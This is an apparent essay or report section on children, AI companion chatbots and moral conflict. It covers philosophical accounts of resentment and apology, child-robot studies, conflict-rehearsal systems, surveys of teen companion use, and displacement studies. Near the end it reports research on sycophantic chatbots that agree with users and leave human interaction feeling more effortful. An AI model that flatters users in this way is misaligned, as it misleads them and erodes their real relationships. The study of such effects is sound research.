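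## Whether a chatbot can be a party to a moral disagreement

Most companions agree with their users because of how companies train and instruct them, but a company could build one that argued. Suppose the 13-year-old's app did. When the 13-year-old describes the quarrel over the secret, the app asks whether the friend knew it was a secret. The 13-year-old tells it to shut up and take their side. The app replies that this was unkind, asks for an apology and refuses to chat about anything else. It accepts the apology only once the 13-year-old shows some understanding of what was wrong. The user can't edit the app's replies, which match word for word what a good friend would have written. If this app supplies the kind of conflict that children learn from, premise 2 is true only of today's products.

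In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) raised a similar question about robots. They imagined an eight-year-old whose robot minder fetches water and plays whatever game he demands, and asked whether designers should make it "push back", as another child would. They saw problems with both options. If the robot obeys every order, the boy might learn to order people around too, or the robot might take their place. But a robot that complains of unfair treatment implies that it has a moral standing it may not have.

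### What the quarrel would lack

In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you resent the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the goodwill or ill will that people show each other. Strawson contrasted them with an objective attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. If your attitude to someone is wholly objective, he wrote, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

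The 13-year-old could easily take this attitude to the app and apologise only to carry on using it. Even if well worded, that would not be an apology in Strawson's sense.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall used a similar example in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If a man is standing on your foot, you can point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone a reason to help, or you can demand that he move. The demand gives him a further reason only if you have the authority to make it and he is answerable to you. Apologising partly means accepting that authority. If the app has no such authority, the 13-year-old owes it nothing, however reasonable its message sounds.

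On this view nobody has been wronged and no apology is due. Critics often add that users can reset a chatbot, but this is a weaker objection, since a company could remove the reset button. Users could still delete the app, just as people can drop a friend, but the friend would remember and might be in the same classroom the next morning.

The other two gaps depend on what the system is. Kahn and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle for the view that robots arguably can never have the qualities that moral standing requires, but other philosophers disagree. If an AI system could suffer and hold people to account, it could be a real party to a moral disagreement, but companies would then need to justify selling it to teenagers for that purpose.

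### What the child might learn anyway

The opposite argument is that a child should learn the same from a friend and an app if the two send identical messages and the child can't tell which is which, because the learning happens in the child. Some theories of peer conflict allow for this. Kohlberg's requires only that the child hear a reason slightly better than their own, and the hedgehog puppet in Li and Tomasello's experiment changed children's answers although it had nothing at stake. One of the ten parents interviewed for *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) hoped children could use disagreements with an AI to practice perspective-taking and conflict resolution.

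But the thought experiment makes the strong assumption that the app's replies are exactly right. A friend who says "that hurt" is usually the best authority on whether it did. An app has no hurt to report, so its saying the same words teaches the child something true only if real friends would be hurt by the same thing. If the app protests at harmless teasing, or accepts a quick "sorry" for a serious betrayal, the child learns something false about how friends react.

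Children also usually know that they are talking to a machine, so what they learn from its protests must depend partly on what they think a machine can feel and what they could owe it. A child who believes that the app is hurt may practise real remorse, though that belief is probably false, while a child who doesn't believe it may practise only the words of an apology.

### What children think they owe a machine

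In the study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that the researchers secretly controlled. Robovie showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, and 94 per cent of the children hugged it. Then an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn at the game and said it had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this wasn't fair and said it was scared of the dark closet, but the experimenter put it in anyway.

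In interviews afterwards, 54 per cent of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. Nearly all (98 per cent) said it would be wrong to do this to a person, and none objected to putting a broom in a closet. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, drawn from Turiel's work. To pass it, a child had to say the act would be wrong even in a country where everyone did it, and to give a reason based on fairness or harm. By this test, 31 per cent judged the treatment of Robovie morally wrong, compared with 74 per cent for a person.

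Most of the children thought Robovie could have a fair complaint, and 88 per cent agreed with it that ending its turn was unfair. Yet only 14 per cent said a person could not own Robovie, and only 11 per cent said a person could not sell it. A child may feel sorry for something that people can buy and sell, but their relationship is hardly the one between equals that Piaget had in mind.

The children did show Robovie some tact. It complimented them on their orange shoes when their shoes were a different color. More than half didn't correct it, and over a third of those said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. One child had only just met Robovie and didn't want to "embarrass him". But hardly any of the children spoke up when the experimenter put Robovie in the closet. Their silence doesn't prove that they didn't care, since an adult was in charge, but it is another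 case in which conduct did not match judgment.

Among the 9-year-olds, 57 per cent thought it wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 70 per cent of the 12-year-olds and 37 per cent of the 15-year-olds. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2024), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, found a similar decline with age in three studies with a total of 415 children and one with 156 adults. In the first study, children aged 4 to 13 heard stories in which a boy pushed over or insulted another boy, a robot or a toy bear. The table shows how much children and adults thought this hurt the victim, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

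| Victim | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Boy | 2.78 | 2.27 |
| Robot | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| Toy bear | 2.04 | 0.86 |

The high score for the bear suggests that some children were playing along with the story. In a later experiment, some gave tokens to a rock when they could have exchanged them for a prize, perhaps because an adult was watching. So the scores probably exaggerate what young children seriously believe about robots. The change with age is more convincing, because it appeared in two further experiments with children aged 5 to 10. Older children were less inclined to think a robot could feel hunger or fear, and in one of these experiments they were also more willing to accept hurting it. But the robot in the stories had a humanlike body, and Reinecke and colleagues caution that children may think differently about chatbots.

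Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Empathy or Utility*, randomly assigned eighty children aged four to eight to a storytelling activity with either a human or an AI partner. The children thought they should treat both well, the human because of the person's needs and feelings, and the AI to keep it useful. They denied that the AI had feelings or physical needs. This seems at odds with the robot's high scores in the table, though children may answer differently about a real storytelling partner than about a robot in a story. If Oh and colleagues are right, a six-year-old who says sorry to a chatbot may be trying to keep it working, much as a careful child would with a tablet.

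A machine's demand for an apology therefore probably carries the least weight in adolescence, when parents are also the poorest substitute for friends. But someone can feel guilty towards a chatbot while knowing that it is not real, as one of the teenagers on Reddit did.

### Other partners that are not quite parties

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark has argued that people treat robots as they treat characters in a play. Kahn and colleagues, discussing this objection, note that nobody in the audience tells the actor playing King Lear that he was foolish to doubt his youngest daughter. They doubt that the children were pretending in this way, because most kept to their views through a long interview in which the researchers sometimes challenged them. They also cite a study in which Rachel Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Those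 who thought it had feelings were not pretending, although children did pretend about a stuffed dog.

Even if Clark is right, people learn from characters. A novel narrated by someone who gave away a friend's secret might show the 13-year-old how that looks from the other side. The reader can't change the narrator's mind or ask for a kinder chapter, so in one way a printed character is harder to influence than a companion. But the book doesn't respond to anything the reader has done. A diary doesn't either, though its writer could reread an unfair page a month later and be embarrassed by it.

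Unlike a chatbot, a pet can be hurt. A child who pulls a dog's tail hears it yelp, and the dog may keep its distance for the rest of the day. Social domain theorists think children learn from having hurt someone. But a dog can't reject an excuse or say what the child should have done instead, as a chatbot can. Children may not distinguish very sharply between pets and machines. In an earlier study that Kahn and colleagues describe, 86 per cent of children granted moral standing to a living dog and 76 per cent to AIBO, a robot dog. However, some of the questions were about whether it was all right to destroy AIBO or throw it away, and a child might say no just because it was expensive.

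Imaginary companions are the closest parallel to the arguing app. Taylor and Mottweiler (2008), in *Imaginary Companions*, estimate that about 65 per cent of children have one by the age of seven, or 37 per cent if special toys don't count. Many of these companions are obliging, but others are bossy and argumentative, refuse to share, or turn up when they like. One child complained that hers "hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair". In a study of 86 children with invisible friends, 83 gave no sign of thinking that the friend was real. Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993), in *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, also found that four-year-olds with imaginary companions could tell fantasy from reality as well as those without.

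Children who could invent a perfectly agreeable friend sometimes invent a difficult one, and they may benefit from it. *Fantastical Play and Imaginary Companions* cites research in which children used the invented friend to practise reconciling with a real one. *The psychological significance of play with imaginary companions in early childhood* suggests that such play lets children experience negative emotions without risk and leads them to negotiate with real people. For example, a girl who wants a place at the table for an invisible friend has to persuade her parents.

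But it isn't clear that the friend's bad behaviour helps. A thesis, *The bully in my mind*, tested this with 107 children aged three to eight. The hypothesis was that even a hostile imaginary companion would benefit a child by giving practice in taking another point of view. Instead, children with negative relationships scored lower on social competence than those with positive ones, whether the friend was imaginary or real. In *Imaginary Companions and Young Children's Coping and Competence*, teachers rated children as more socially competent if the child and the imaginary companion were equals than if one was in charge. That fits Piaget's emphasis on relationships between equals, but both results are correlations, and children who get on well with others may imagine better friendships.

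These cases count against a strict version of premise 2, which says that a child can learn nothing from a conflict unless the other party is someone the child can wrong. Books and invented friends can broaden a child's view of a quarrel without being parties to it, and an arguing chatbot could do more, because it can produce objections the child had not thought of. None of them gives a child the experience of having to answer to someone with a right to complain, though an arguing chatbot would imitate it. Whether the imitation is good enough is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from systems people use to practise for real disputes.

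### Practising a quarrel

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-tested system, which plays the other side of a dispute with adult users. An ordinary language model made a poor opponent because it gave in within a few messages, even when the user had offered nothing. The researchers therefore made the system choose a negotiating strategy for the opponent and score how close the two sides were to settling before writing each reply. The system also suggests other things the user could have said.

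Forty American adults took part in the study. All of them watched a four-minute video on handling conflict and received a list of strategies, and half also practised with the simulated opponent. Each then argued by text chat with a researcher who was playing a role and didn't know which training the participant had received. On average, those who had practised referred to either side's needs 3.0 times, compared with 1.5 for the others, and made 2.9 proposals, compared with 1.5. They used threats or coercion 1.0 times, compared with 2.9.

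This is a strong result for a small experiment, and it measures how people behaved with another person. But the quarrel was with a stranger, about an invented problem, and came straight after the training. The comparison group had no practice partner, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot is as good a partner as a human. Practice also didn't overcome unwillingness. One participant who had practised said that once the other person was rude, "I did not want them to get their way".

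Skill at settling disputes is also not quite the same as moral understanding. The system classifies appeals to a standard of fairness, such as "I was on call yesterday, and we rotate the job", as competitive moves. It would therefore treat the child at the wall who asked for the same rule on both drainpipe shots as escalating the quarrel. In Tomasello's account, children come to understand what is fair through such appeals to a shared standard. Rehearsal may therefore help people reach agreement without improving their judgment of whether the agreement is just.

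The nearest equivalent for children is a group chat that *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026) tested in Israel with 28 children aged 9 to 11. In the chat, two AI characters argue because Sagi won't invite his friend Reut to his boys-only birthday party, and she is upset. The child joins in, and a third character, Lilo, coaches them. If the child writes something hurtful, Lilo tells them to stop. If a message is doubtful, it suggests considering the other side, and if a message is good, it praises it.

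After one session of about 18 minutes, the children's average rating of their ability to cope with unpleasant messages rose from 4.85 to 5.77. They also felt better able to respond when another child was the target, but the strategies they said they would use hardly changed. The study had no comparison group, and children may well feel more confident just after having fun with an adult's new app. Their confidence also may not reflect skill. In the experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, participants generally rated their own handling of conflict less favourably after the live quarrel, including those who had handled it better.

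The children's comments to the interviewers are more revealing. One girl said that classmates on WhatsApp may still resent a bad message days later, whereas she could write anything to an AI without being judged. This makes the chat a good place to try things out, but it also means that the child never has to face someone who remembers, which Youniss considers the source of much of the learning. Another child found the characters too stubborn, since real friends usually change their minds. The girl who had used the word "empathetic" noticed that neither character remarked on it, as children her age would have done. The whole exercise depends on the characters behaving like real friends, and in these small ways they did not.

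The child in this chat is also a bystander who helps to settle somebody else's argument. Nobody has betrayed the child's confidence or left the child off the list. One girl's friends had fought that day, and she had failed to make peace between them. She thought that helping "someone who isn't real" had taught her how to do it better, but no one checked whether it had.

Elbaum and colleagues mention two earlier findings relevant to her chances. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues found in 2021 that children quickly pick up routines from conversational agents, but decide whether to use those routines with people based on the situation. In a randomized study of IMBUE, a practice system for adults, people who received feedback gained more than those who had only the simulated conversation. Some of the benefit of these systems may therefore come from the feedback rather than the simulated conversation.

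### Robots as disputants and mediators

Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution*, also made the child the mediator. Twelve pupils aged 9 to 11 mediated between two quarrelling characters, which were small crocheted robots for half the pupils and voices and pictures on a tablet for the rest. The pupils read from a script, sometimes choosing the right phrase from three, and the script always led to a settlement. Most pupils liked the exercise, and many said it made them feel better about themselves. But their quiz scores showed no learning about mediation, and the robots did no better than the tablet. With six pupils in each group, only a very large difference between the groups would have shown up.

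A robot can instead help children settle their own disagreements. Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018), in *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, had 32 pairs of children aged three to six play for 50 minutes with Keepon, a small robot controlled by a person out of sight. With half the pairs, chosen at random, Keepon pointed out when a dispute over a toy was starting and suggested constructive ways to settle it. With the others, it only announced the activities. The children were more likely to resolve their disputes constructively when Keepon intervened, and much of the benefit seemed to come from flagging the dispute early.

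This arrangement is compatible with Strawson's and Darwall's accounts, because both children want the toy, either can wrong the other, and the robot makes no claim of its own. The Keepon study is also the only one of these studies with minors that measured what children did in real disputes with each other. But it measured this while Keepon was in the room, and the pairs may have gone back to grabbing once the robot was gone.

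## How many young people use AI companions, and for what

Few children have used Keepon or Lilo's group chat. The AI that American children use most is ChatGPT, usually on their own phone or computer. Premise 3 depends on how many of them use such a chatbot as a companion and how often they return to it. Estimates for American teenagers range from about one in eight to nearly three in four, largely because the surveys measured different things.

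### American teenagers

The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Respondents could count apps such as Character.AI and Replika, role-play with characters from shows, games or books, and ChatGPT or Claude if they used them as companions. The definition excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions.

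Of the teenagers surveyed, 72 per cent had used an AI companion, made up of 52 per cent who used one at least a few times a month and 20 per cent who had tried one or used one only rarely. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by California's school boards association, adds that 21 per cent used one a few times a week and 13 per cent daily.

The figure of 72 per cent is probably too high. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots despite the definition, though he still thought many were using companions.

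A survey by the Pew Research Center gives more reason to doubt Common Sense Media's figure. Pew questioned 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, and weighted the answers to represent teenagers who live with their parents. MediaPost's *AI Chatbots Join Social Media In Teens' Digital Lives* reports that nearly two-thirds said they used an AI chatbot of any kind. Companion users should be fewer than chatbot users, yet Common Sense Media's figure for companions is higher than Pew's for all chatbots. Some of the gap may arise because Common Sense Media counted teenagers who had tried a companion and stopped. Only 9 per cent of Pew's respondents used Character.AI, compared with 59 per cent who used ChatGPT.

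Pew also found that 16 per cent of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. Both are percentages of all teenagers, including those who never use chatbots.

In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), only one in three teenagers had used a companion for social interaction or a relationship, including role-play, romance, emotional support, friendship and practising conversation. So more than half of the teenagers who had used a companion had not, by their own account, used it socially. Many were presumably curious or wanted entertainment.

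### Children from the age of nine

Common Sense Media ran two surveys in 2026 that included younger children. For one, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, the polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March. The survey defined AI broadly, from ChatGPT to the summaries above Google's search results, and had no separate category for companions. When children named the AI they used most, 40 per cent said ChatGPT, and too few named companion apps for these to appear in the published list. How ChatGPT responds to a child who has quarrelled with a friend therefore probably affects many more children than how Replika responds.

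Of the children who used AI, 37 per cent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32 per cent of all the children, because 14 per cent did not use AI. The share among users rose with age, from 29 per cent of those aged 9 to 12 to 48 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. The largest group of those who had these discussions did so less than once a month. Five per cent of AI users had them daily and another 8 per cent weekly.

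When the researchers asked children whom they would go to first about their feelings or a personal problem, 56 per cent chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent a friend and 5 per cent a chatbot.

The second survey, of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, appeared in October. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that the share who had used a chatbot or companion rose from 36 per cent at age 9 to 55 per cent at 11 and 73 per cent at 13. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Almost half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one or the other, but this includes children who had used ChatGPT only once. Because the survey counted chatbots and companions together, it does not show how many had used a companion.

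In the March survey, 58 per cent of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, more than in October. The October survey covered chatbot use in free time, so it probably missed children who had used chatbots only at school.

Most of the younger users did not seem very attached to these products. Only 15 per cent of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed using AI "a lot". When researchers asked all the children which one platform they couldn't live without, 4 per cent chose ChatGPT, while 66 per cent of the 9- to 12-year-olds chose YouTube. But these answers are mostly about a general-purpose tool, and a small group of children devoted to a companion would barely affect the percentages.

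Younger users may be more drawn to a chatbot that appears among their friends. Snapchat put its chatbot, My AI, at the top of each user's list of conversations. In a 2025 study, Gaëlle Vanhoffelen and her colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium surveyed 303 adolescents, with an average age of nearly 16, about My AI. The younger ones were more likely to use it and reported more positive emotions from talking to it. The researchers found no reliable difference between girls and boys, or between adolescents from richer and poorer families. The sample was small, and the researchers surveyed the adolescents only once, so the study can't show whether they lose interest as they get older.

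None of these surveys included children under nine, so the figures don't cover children as young as the two who put the AI toy Gremmy to bed.

### Other countries

*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,010 American, 928 Brazilian and 1,076 French teenagers aged 13 to 17. Researchers at the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital conducted it in November and December 2025. All the teenagers had already used a chatbot, so the percentages describe users only. The survey's definition of chatbots included ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI. About 31 per cent of the Americans, 34 per cent of the Brazilians and 14 per cent of the French said they often or almost always used chatbots to socialise, for instance for companionship. Among the Americans, 39 per cent of boys and 24 per cent of girls said this.

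The same laboratory worked with Gallup on an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and Gallup published the results in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. These figures cover all respondents, many of whom were adults. Almost half of the Australians who had AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

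About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have a strong friendship in person. These figures do not show how companions affect those friendships.

Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar figure from another international survey. More than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries told Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, that they had an AI companion. Most of those who did said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members.

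In Britain, the charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 for a 2025 report. It found that 64 per cent used chatbots, and that 35 per cent of those users, or about 22 per cent of all the children surveyed, said talking to one was like talking to a friend. A child can say this without thinking of the chatbot as a friend.

### Why 72, 33 and 12 per cent can all be right

The table sets out what each of the main figures counts.

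| Figure | Source | Whom it describes | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | Common Sense Media, 2025 | All Americans aged 13–17 | Had used a digital friend or character, or a chatbot as one |
| 33% | Common Sense Media, 2025 | All Americans aged 13–17 | Had used a companion for social interaction or a relationship |
| 33% | Gallup, 2026, as told by Gault | All respondents aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Had used AI as a companion |
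| 31% | Bickham and colleagues, 2025 | American chatbot users aged 13–17 | Often or almost always used a chatbot to socialise |
| 12% | Pew, 2025 | All Americans aged 13–17 | Had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice |
| 5% | Common Sense Media, March 2026 | All Americans aged 9–17 | Would go to a chatbot first with feelings or a personal problem |

A boy who role-plays with a cartoon pirate on Character.AI counts towards the 72 per cent and the first 33 per cent. He counts towards Pew's 12 per cent only if he also gets comfort or advice from the pirate. The 13-year-old who told an app about the quarrel over the secret counts towards the 12 per cent, but counts towards the 72 per cent only if they thought of the app as a companion. The two figures of 33 per cent match by coincidence, since they come from different questions and different populations.

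Pew's 12 per cent is harder to reconcile with the 32 per cent of children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI by March 2026. Use may have grown in the five months between the surveys. The difference in wording may matter more, because a teenager can ask ChatGPT what to text an angry friend without thinking of this as emotional support. Only about 11 per cent of all children in the March survey discussed such things at least weekly, so Pew's respondents may have been describing more regular use.

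News reports sometimes blur these distinctions. Axios wrote that more than half of the 72 per cent used companions at least a few times a month. The true share is nearly three-quarters, because the 52 per cent who used them that often is a share of all teenagers. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four out of five teenagers use chatbots for those two purposes. This combined figure can be accurate even if most of them only want help with homework.

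### Advice about a friend, or a chatbot as a friend

Twice as many people in the Gallup survey had asked AI for advice as had used it as a companion. Some of that advice is about other people. A 14-year-old French boy told Bickham and colleagues that he had asked a chatbot about a disagreement with a friend, and it "told me to just talk to him". A 16-year-old Brazilian girl had ChatGPT write her replies to a boy she liked, because she was too in love to talk to him properly. CBS News describes an American high-school student who had a chatbot write the message ending his two-year relationship.

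All three were using a chatbot to deal with another person. A 13-year-old American girl in the same survey as the French boy described a quite different use, calling AI her "new best friend mother sister father brother and partner". She may have been joking, but a survey question about "using AI for relationships" could count all four of them.

A companion can take up much of the time a child would have spent with friends only once using it becomes a habit, but advice can do good or harm in one conversation, as when the French boy's chatbot sent him back to his friend. The worry about direct influence therefore applies to many more young people than the worry about displacement, including some who would never call a chatbot a companion.

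Young people also commonly use AI to rehearse conversations, though the survey categories are broad. In the March survey, 40 per cent of AI users had practised conversations or social skills with it, slightly more than had discussed their feelings. This could include preparing for a French oral exam or a job interview as well as an apology. In Bickham and colleagues' survey, 44 per cent of the Brazilians frequently used AI for role-play, a category that explicitly includes practice in speaking. Neither survey shows how many children went on to have the conversation they had practised.

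### Hours and heavy users

In the October survey, children who had used AI the previous day spent about an hour on it, whether they were under or over 13. A typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, and a typical 9- to 12-year-old about five. That hour of AI use includes all free-time chatbot use, so the average time spent on companionship must be shorter. We can learn little from an average about the few children who might spend whole evenings with a companion. Those children matter most to premise 3 if the main danger is that some children stop dealing with friends altogether.

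In March, 5 per cent of American AI users aged 9 to 17 said they discussed feelings or personal problems with AI every day. That is about 4 per cent of all American children that age, or roughly one and a half million. This is the best estimate, but it is rough because it rests on the answers of around 50 children, and a daily conversation may last only two minutes. In 2025, 13 per cent of teenagers used companions daily, but that figure includes those who used them purely for entertainment.

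Among the Americans whom Bickham and colleagues surveyed, 49 per cent of daily users agreed that they had developed a close relationship with their chatbot, compared with 17 per cent of less frequent users. Of the daily users, 46 per cent said they thought of their chatbot as a real person.

There is reason to doubt that these figures apply to teenagers generally. The researchers recruited from a commercial panel of people who had agreed to take surveys, and 44 of the 1,010 Americans (about 4 per cent) said they attended a private boarding school, compared with well under 1 per cent of teenagers nationally. Either the panel was unusual or some of its members answered carelessly, although the researchers had removed those who failed attention checks. In the March survey, only 19 per cent of daily AI users agreed with the milder statement that AI sometimes understood them better than most people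 did.

The difference between daily and occasional users is more believable than the exact percentages because it also appeared in Brazil and, less strongly, in France. It is unclear whether daily use makes a chatbot feel like a friend or whether teenagers who already see it as one use it every day.

### What companies' own data would add

Companies could answer some of these questions much better than surveys can. They record how long each user talks, at what hour, and how often the user returns. They could also count how many conversations are about a quarrel with a friend, and in how many of those the chatbot suggested talking to the friend.

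Little data on what minors use AI chatbots for is public. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and academic colleagues classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages and found that 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent games and role-play. The study left out users who had said they were under 18. It also counted messages, whereas surveys count people. A teenager who sends ChatGPT 98 messages about homework and two about a friend adds very little to the share of messages about relationships, but counts fully in a survey of how many people use AI to talk about them.

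Character.AI said in 2025 that fewer than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, but that figure relied on the ages users gave, so children who claimed to be adults were counted as adults. The March survey may also have missed some young users, because SSRS reached the children through their parents, and children who hide their use of a companion from their parents may also hide it from a researcher.

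Even complete records of app use would leave out the rest of a child's social life. They could show that a 13-year-old spent half an hour telling an app about a quarrel with a friend, but not whether the child would otherwise have called the friend. To find that out, researchers would need to combine the records with information about the same children's friendships, collected over months.

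## Whether companions displace time and dealings with peers

Premise 3, that companions reduce conflict with peers or the willingness to work through it, depends on what young people would have done otherwise. Without the app, the 13-year-old might have rung the friend, but might also have talked to a parent, played a video game or gone to bed early. If the app replaced only the video game, it didn't reduce contact with the friend.

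### Time, function and appeal

A companion can displace dealings with other people in three ways. The first is by taking up time. A girl who chats with a character from four until six can't spend those two hours at a friend's house, though the same is true of television or piano practice.

A companion can also take over something a friend used to do. A 13-year-old may see a friend as often as before but now tell the chatbot about a quarrel instead of telling the friend. These conversations may take only a few minutes, so a study that counted hours would miss the change. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes companions as an "always available emotional entry point" for teenagers who want to confide in someone.

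A companion can also make other people less appealing because they seem like harder work. Someone used to instant and patient understanding may find it tiresome to explain things to a friend who interrupts and gets the details wrong.

Losing time with peers is probably the least important of these for moral development, if the benefits of conflict level off as Laursen and Hafen suppose. A child who stops talking through quarrels with the friend involved loses more, even if the two still have lunch together every day.

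The loss also affects people who never use a companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living with AI Companions* that when someone turns to a chatbot, that person's friends and family lose company and support. The friend who passed on the secret, for example, may have wanted a chance to explain.

### The same argument about the internet

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1990s. In 1998 Robert Kraut and his colleagues reported on 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles and feel lonelier. But when the researchers followed up a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared. In a new group, people who used the internet more generally fared better, especially if they were outgoing or already had plenty of support.

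In 2007, Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter published a survey of 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds that tested whether online contact displaces time with friends or stimulates friendship. Those who used instant messaging more also spent more time with their friends and reported higher well-being. They found no such benefit for public chatrooms, where users often met strangers.

A third idea is that online contact makes up for a lack of contact offline. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* applies all of these ideas to chatbots, but notes that a chatbot's support doesn't come from a real person. This seriously limits the comparison, because a Dutch teenager's instant message reached a friend, who could take offence or suggest meeting at the weekend. A companion can stimulate friendship only indirectly, for instance by cheering someone up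 or suggesting what to say.

Companions may not always displace peers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which a companion reduced loneliness, compared with no intervention, and also made participants feel more connected to their university. If the companion had displaced peers, we would expect participants to feel less connected, although feeling connected to a university is very different from making up with a friend.

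### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence that chatbots reduce contact with people comes from users who mostly weren't looking for company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages.

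Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the group without AI. This group also reported meeting more people in person, by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, though it grew over the two weeks. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later, those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely.

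These participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT seems to have displaced small favours, since without it some people asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Of those who described how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42 per cent reported little or no change.

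People who had had their accounts for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but those who used it most each day did not, as they should have if lost hours were the main cause. This fits better with AI replacing some of what people do for each other than with AI taking up their time. A teenager who asks ChatGPT about tonight's homework may no longer message a classmate, and the two may then miss whatever else they might have talked about.

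The participants knew what they had given up, and all had been willing to give it up for $40 a week, so some may have expected to feel better. About 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, which could also have distorted the comparison. More meetings give people more chances to disagree, but Zhao and colleagues counted how often people met, not how often they disagreed.

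The evidence on time is weaker for companions. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with other people in person. The correlations were modest, between -0.14 and -0.17. Because the researchers measured time with people only at the second survey, they can't tell whether it had fallen since the first. Intensive users were also less likely to return, so the second survey underrepresents the people of most concern.

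### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined appeal directly in five studies of American adults.

Researchers first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from a chatbot, but valued practical information about equally from either. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with a chatbot instructed either to agree with the user or to stay neutral. The agreeable chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for understanding and recognition, but no higher for practical information.

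A third study tested how one such conversation affects the next conversation with a person. Each of 592 participants named someone they would normally turn to, discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). This feeling is one way a chatbot could take over a friend's role, because people who feel they have talked enough have less reason to call a friend. But the researchers did not check whether participants later talked to the person they had named.

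The main study lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 adults. Three groups had 12 conversations each, with an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, and a fourth used no chatbot. Many of the topics invited bad decisions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

Users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the user of the agreeable chatbot would be less satisfied about 56 times in 100. But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (a difference of -0.03).

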